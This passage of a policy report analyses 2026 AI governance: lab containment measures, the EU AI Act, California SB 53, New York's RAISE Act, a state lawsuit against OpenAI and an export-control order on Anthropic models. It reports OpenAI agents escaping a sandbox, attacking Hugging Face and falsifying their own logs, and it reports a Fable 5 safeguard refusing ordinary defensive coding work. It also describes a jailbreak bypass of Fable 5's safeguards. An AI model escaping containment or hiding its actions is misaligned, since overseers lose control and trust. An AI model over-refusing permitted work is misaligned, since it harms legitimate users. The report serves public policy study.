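OpenAI made several of its emergency measures routine that autumn. Its strongest models now train without live internet access and continually test their own containment. The work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

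A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system connects all the research work in which models produce output, and that output stops if the system fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time people need to decide. Under the August rule, raising an alert and checking whether it was false could together take an hour, so for alerts that do not stop work automatically, most of the delay would come before anyone used the new system.

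OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing advanced reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. By November 18, OpenAI had made safety cases part of the process set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one review before employees can use it outside research and another before public release.

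These procedures bring OpenAI closer to a precommitted response than its framework did in August. Staff can observe what triggers the automatic stop, and the action follows without a meeting. The reviews leave more to judgment, since their value depends on what evidence the reviewers demand and whether they ever refuse.

### The laboratories on the three tests

The interventions were mostly proportionate. OpenAI paused training twice, once for two weeks and once for 11 days, and the September halt left public services running. Anthropic's limit on Mythos Preview was broader, keeping the model from nearly all customers, but it still let many defenders use it. If anything, OpenAI did too little in August, since containment failed again a month later.

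Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that had led OpenAI to pause, Axios reported. 北京商报 later wrote that Anthropic had disclosed three escapes from external test environments and had suspended nonessential training in some of its systems. If the newspaper is right about the suspension, Anthropic too improvised a partial pause that its policy did not require.

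The companies' conduct was more credible than their written policies. Managers repeatedly accepted delays and lost sales, which counts against the cynical view that no developer would hold back a valuable model. But Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before it had to keep it, and OpenAI continued some work on a model that it thought might be critical. Several of the most restrictive steps may not have been prompted by a threshold. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for the abilities that made Mythos Preview dangerous, and OpenAI acted on observed behavior when it cut off the long-running model in July, stopped training in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Only the August pause had a capability threshold among its stated causes, and OpenAI chose the length and scope of that pause itself. These cases show that managers were cautious in 2026, but not what they or their successors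 would do under greater commercial pressure.

The restrictions were easy to reverse. OpenAI resumed training within weeks each time, whereas the government's first gain-of-function pause lasted 38 months. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz recorded in his newsletter. The abandoned training run was a lasting loss, but it fell on OpenAI. The companies could end a restriction quickly, and Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause, because they needed nobody else's consent. A government that wanted the restrictions to last would have had to write them into law.

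## What governments wrote into AI law in advance, 2024 to 2026

Three governments have turned parts of the laboratories' policies into legal duties. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to publish a safety framework and carry it out. None of the three laws requires a regulator to act when a model turns out more capable than expected, although the EU's regulator has the power to.

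| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Nearly the same as California |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
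| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Government action required at a capability threshold | None, but the Commission may have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None | None |

### The European Commission's powers over a model

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Once a developer knows that a model will use more than 10²⁵ operations in training, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can also add a model trained with less computing power to this class, based on evidence such as its test results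 and number of users.

The Act also has a procedure that suits a capability surprise:

1. A panel of independent scientists may send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.
2. The Commission may demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model itself.
3. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may request measures to reduce it.
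4. The Commission may request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
5. The Commission may fine a developer that does not comply.

Every step is optional, so the Commission could lawfully do nothing after the scientists raise an alarm. Oddly, Article 93 requires a worrying evaluation before the Commission can request risk-reducing measures, but a withdrawal or recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, make any commitments the developer offers binding, and close the case. Article 93 sets no condition for lifting a restriction.

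The duties on developers have applied since August 2, 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have ordered any developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would do little about a model still in testing, since the developer has not yet put it on the market.

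### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a more detailed Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, developers define risk levels by what a model can do and decide which levels are acceptable. If they find a model's risk unacceptable, they must take measures such as delaying its release, adding safeguards or withdrawing it.

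This is very close to an if-then commitment, and the developer still sets the trigger and judges whether a model has reached it. It improves on a purely voluntary policy because signatories must send their frameworks and a report on each model's risks to the Commission's AI Office, so officials can question a doubtful judgment without waiting for an accident. Signatories also have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

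### A company's own plan becomes law in California

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of unreleased models and the use of outside testers. The law does not set the capability thresholds or safeguards itself. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, but a developer that makes few commitments has fewer ways to incur one.

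SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework. The developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so it could lower a threshold and explain why up to a month later. The law would not have prevented a change like Anthropic's withdrawal of its general promise to pause in February 2026. It does make unannounced changes risky, and it prohibits materially false statements about compliance.

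Most of the state's own duties concern information. The Office of Emergency Services must receive and review reports of "critical safety incidents". It also receives confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that developers use internally. From January 2027, it must produce an annual report on incidents with the companies' names removed. Another department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered, but only the legislature can change them.

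In the law's preamble, legislators wrote that prompt reports would help the government "respond effectively in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but they did not say what the response would be. No official has to order a test, call a meeting or seek a court order when a model crosses a threshold in its developer's framework.

The penalty is small for the companies concerned. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 18 minutes, while the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $900 million. Legislators lowered the cap from $10 million while amending the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

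### New York follows California

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. They then removed this prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, called the remaining differences "minor but meaningful".

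Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same measure of computing power. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research by universities. It also makes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for supervision. According to National Law Review, that office is likely to be demanding, because the department has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement against financial firms. If so, the same duties could have more effect in New York than in California, whose emergency agency has no comparable tradition of inspecting companies.

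### The attack that nobody had to report

SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require death, injury or the harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, so the exclusion does not cover its test, although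 KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes that kind of test.

The official view is therefore open to question. Later in August, METR reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer. OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is debatable.

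Like the capital ratios at Silicon Valley Bank, the trigger measured something other than the danger that appeared. A loss of control that injures nobody can still be a valuable warning, and a reporting law is most useful when it collects such warnings. The emergency office defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that legislators did not mean SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That exclusion is reasonable for ordinary break-ins, but less so for break-ins by the developer's own model.

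State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, also criticized the veto. In national security, he said, "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do about it". But the final version of the RAISE Act also leaves that decision until after an attack.

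OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On August 22, 2026, it asked legislators to expand the law's safeguards, though their session ended nine days later. According to the blogger Goryachev, OpenAI proposed adding monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Both additions address what went wrong in July.

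### Rules that wait for a capability

Governments have mostly written unconditional rules, which apply to every large developer from the start, whatever its models can do. Examples include the duties to publish a framework and report incidents. Governments have mostly left conditional rules, which take effect once a model has a certain ability, to the companies' frameworks. A conditional law could, for example, require a developer to keep a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon off the market until an outside body has approved the safeguards.

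Conditional rules are attractive because nobody has to adopt heavy safeguards before there is a danger. They also apply to the ability itself, while unconditional rules have to use a stand-in, such as computing power or revenue. Newsom argued similarly in his veto message on SB 1047 that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes critics' fear that such a threshold would capture routine work and miss smaller, more efficiently trained models with dangerous abilities.

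This could happen within a year if the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds annually. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today is above California's threshold, but a year later a developer could build an equally capable one with about 0.7 × 10²⁶ and face none of SB 53's duties for it. The EU can partly remedy this by adding individual models to its list, provided officials learn about them.

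The best argument for unconditional rules is that a conditional rule can't apply until somebody finds the dangerous ability. If only the developer can test for it, and finding it would be expensive, the developer has a reason not to look hard. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which early laws may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise favors starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

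Unconditional rules are also easier to apply. A developer can estimate its computing power before training begins, but often cannot know what the model will be able to do. Unconditional rules can cover bad behavior as well as ability, which matters because OpenAI's most restrictive steps in 2026 were mostly responses to what its models did without permission.

But publishing information does not by itself stop anything. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this objection and quotes the expert report behind SB 53 as saying that transparency alone is insufficient. The group campaigns for stricter AI laws, but the attack on Hugging Face supports its view. Even if the law had required OpenAI to report the attack within 15 days, the state would have had no next step to take.

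Rules that require reports work best alongside rules that require regulators to act. US banking law has both: every bank reports its capital, and regulators must act when it falls too low. The American AI laws require similar reports but do not require regulators to act on them. Legislators would have struggled to write good requirements of that kind in 2025, when even the companies' thresholds were vague. But they could have required a more modest step, such as an outside test within 30 days of a developer reporting that a model had reached a threshold.

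### California sues OpenAI under older laws

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, neither of which is SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code, dating from 1872, that lets public officials act against a public nuisance.

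In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and of misleading customers and the public about its controls. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

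Bonta wants the court to impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to stop the conduct. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the penalties as damages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that Pusateri also said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. California defendants generally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was probably not due until mid-December.

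SB 53 looks relevant to several of the accusations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its published framework. But SB 53 provides only for a penalty, while the older laws let a judge order a company to change its conduct. Penalties under the older laws may also be larger. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted a million misled customers separately, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion. SB 53 leaves room for such a case by making its duties cumulative with those under other laws.

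Other states have turned to general law, which has the advantage that nobody needs to foresee the technology. MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Alabama used its consumer protection laws to demand documents from OpenAI. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

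They also have the weaknesses of the SEC's crypto cases. A nuisance statute doesn't specify how strong a test environment has to be or how closely staff must watch it, though OpenAI did not need a special rule to know that its systems should not break into another company's computers. A court may also take years to decide. A public nuisance case that California cities and counties brought against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Bonta can ask for a quicker temporary order, but a judge would then have to set terms for AI testing with little time and limited technical help.

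### The laws on the three tests

The new laws place proportionate requirements on companies. They apply mainly to developers of very large models, most of whom already had safety policies, and they require paperwork more than changes to products. They are too narrow as warning systems, at least in California, where the law did not require a report of the most serious known loss of control. The EU's power to recall a model is much broader, and it is unknown whether the Commission would use it proportionately.

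Credibility is the main weakness, because companies can expect to have to publish a framework but have less reason to fear the consequences of breaking it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least twice. Nolan (2026) reported in February, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that OpenAI disputed the earlier accusation. In September, the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California does not appear to have collected any penalties under SB 53. There is also no promised government response to a dangerous capability for companies to take into account.

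Disclosure duties are easy to reverse because a legislature can repeal them, and they keep no product off the market in the meantime. A recall under the AI Act could do lasting damage to a developer's business, and its length would be hard to predict because the Act sets no condition for ending it. These judgments rest almost entirely on the texts of the laws. In early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the Commission's enforcement powers for four, the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect, and California's suit was less than three weeks old.

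## The export-control order on two Anthropic models, April to June 2026

When US officials concluded in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, threatened national security, no federal law set out how they should respond. The Commerce Department used export controls, which the government normally uses to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign rivals. About a day after senior officials heard that researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, the department barred foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the department lifted the order 18 days later.

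### Two months of alarm

Officials had worried about Anthropic's models since April, when the company gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of software and networks. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, largely because attackers could use such a model to threaten the financial system.

Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. After talks failed, the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

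Anthropic and officials then quarreled over who could use Mythos. Officials approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, some officials wanted export controls before anyone had reported a flaw in Fable 5.

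Meanwhile, the White House had drafted an executive order on testing new models. It invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing on May 21 but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on flights, according to Lawfare. President Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reported that he feared the order could shrink the US lead over China. The draft asked developers to submit certain models for review at least 90 days before release. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, listed Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks among the order's opponents and OpenAI among its supporters.

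### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a milder version on June 2. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide which models qualify.

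In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer does not limit agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department did not strictly violate it ten days later. But a developer who read the order could reasonably have concluded that it needed no permission to release a model.

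The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several possible gaps in the framework: major developers might decline to take part, the threshold might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks. In June the main gap was timing. Agencies had until August 1 to write the threshold and the procedure, but Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 53 days earlier.

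However, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's standards institute, already tested new models under voluntary agreements with developers. It had no power to stop a release.

### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch date several times and officials did not object.

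On June 10, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger government powers over AI in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). He described political institutions as slow and wanted independent experts to test advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that he thought Trump's order should have made such tests mandatory and that the government should be able to block a dangerous release. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

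By then, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading companies' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

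An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on the morning of Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Someone at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified "national security threat". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

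Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied "until further notice" and set no condition Anthropic could meet to have it lifted. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so Anthropic had no stated rationale to respond to.

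### Why a ban on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. US export rules list many items that companies need a license to send abroad. Such a letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, privately tell one company that it also needs a license for something else. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

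The requirement takes effect at once because BIS is addressing one company instead of writing a rule for an industry, so it does not have to publish a proposal or consider public comments. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licenses.

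These letters are even more improvised than the SEC's lawsuits against crypto firms. Coinbase kept operating while it argued its case in court, but Anthropic had to comply before it could argue its case.

The restriction applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national on US soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers students and workers on temporary visas but not permanent residents. The order therefore covered many customers in the United States and some of Anthropic's researchers.

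Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that evening. It could not determine nationality from a customer's location or credit card, and each mistake could have broken the law. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose by making it obvious how disruptive the order was. But most companies' lawyers would probably have advised a complete shutdown because criminal penalties were possible.

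### Is using a model an export?

If an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a mistake in a program, the model runs in a data center in the United States and only the answer goes back to Toronto. Legal scholars disagree about whether Anthropic has then exported anything that the Commerce Department can control.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible but uncertain, depending on what it was trying to control. The law clearly applies to the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees with access to them, some of whom might be the people best able to fix the flaw.

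The government could instead try to control what the model writes. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, and some of the model's answers might fit that definition. This would hardly justify denying the engineer in Toronto help with ordinary code, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

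Controlling all remote use of a model is the hardest to justify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release", because a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

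The best counterargument concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way, so the government could argue that access gradually gives the technology away. The essay replies that the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

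The department's own past positions also weaken its case. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export, and all three opinions were still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters would have had little reason to propose it if they thought the department already had this power.

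The legal provisions Lutnick cited raised further doubts. One was a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he restricted access for people from every country. The other was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked him whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process they believed this power required. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained twelve questions, including what evidence he had and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted.

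The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary remote use, while the government has a reasonable case for controlling access to the weights. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A court might have settled the matter, but the government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left a judge with little reason to rule on it.

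### Two accounts of the flaw

The next day, Sacks, who advises Trump, gave the administration's account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then reluctantly issued the order. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the flaw.

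Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as a narrow flaw that had exposed a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic said that it, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company expected people to find narrow ways around the safeguards because no developer knows how to prevent this completely.

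Anthropic's later tests supported most of this account. They also showed that Fable 5 had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

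Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (2026), Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said he had seen no evidence of Fable doing anything in the report that other public models could not. He organized an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed it, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

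Both sides can be right about the bypass. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone could bypass them without getting close to anything dangerous. Amazon showed that people could bypass the filters, but the government has not published evidence that they could reach the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

The accounts conflict more directly over what happened on June 12. Officials say they asked for a fix and Anthropic refused, while people close to Anthropic say a demand came without warning or details. Both sides agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials first asked.

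### Partial relief, and a limit on OpenAI

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by June 16. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, later took a leading role and met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a lower profile. People familiar with the talks said this reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

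On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

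Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so the model with stronger safeguards stayed offline longer. This makes some sense, because the government could examine a hundred organizations one by one but had to rely on Anthropic's filters to control the public's use of Fable 5. Still, nobody had reported a problem with how vetted users behaved, so it is hard to see why Mythos 5 had to go offline at all.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

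OpenAI agreed and released a preview on June 26 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to release the model in stages, but not that officials would approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept good tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

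OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its own framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks for an attack but did not complete a working one unaided. However, it rivaled Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. That remark, made after the fact by an unnamed official, may be the closest thing to a public trigger in the affair.

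CAISI ran more tests on GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced a general launch for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the launch. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
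|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | General public | Vetted defenders | General public |
| What the government did | Required a license | Required a license | Made a request |
| When | Three days after launch | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody | Nobody until June 26, then over 100 US organizations | About 20 approved companies at first |
| End of the restriction | June 30 | June 30 | General launch set for July 9 |

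No law required OpenAI to wait, as the White House said, but OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's best models off the market, so the request was voluntary mainly in form. In July, when a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### The terms of June 30

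Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three promises that Anthropic had made in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

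Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. As Spencer Fane points out, Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, and the detailed terms of the promises remain secret.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the earlier ones that had led to the ban. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

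The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Security staff had already complained that Fable 5 refused much of their ordinary defensive work, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* predicted that the change would make this worse. If Anthropic was right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the classifier barely hindered attackers and made Fable 5 slightly less useful to honest programmers.

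Anthropic also announced that it would give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It committed to sharing new safeguards with the government for testing and setting aside computing power for government research.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft uses four criteria:

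1. how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little work it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
4. how easily other people can find the method.

Amazon's finding would apparently score low on the first criterion, since much weaker models could do the same things. If officials had agreed to such a scale in May, they could have asked for a score on June 12 before choosing a response. The scale would still need a threshold for government action and someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

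### Overreaction or necessary speed?

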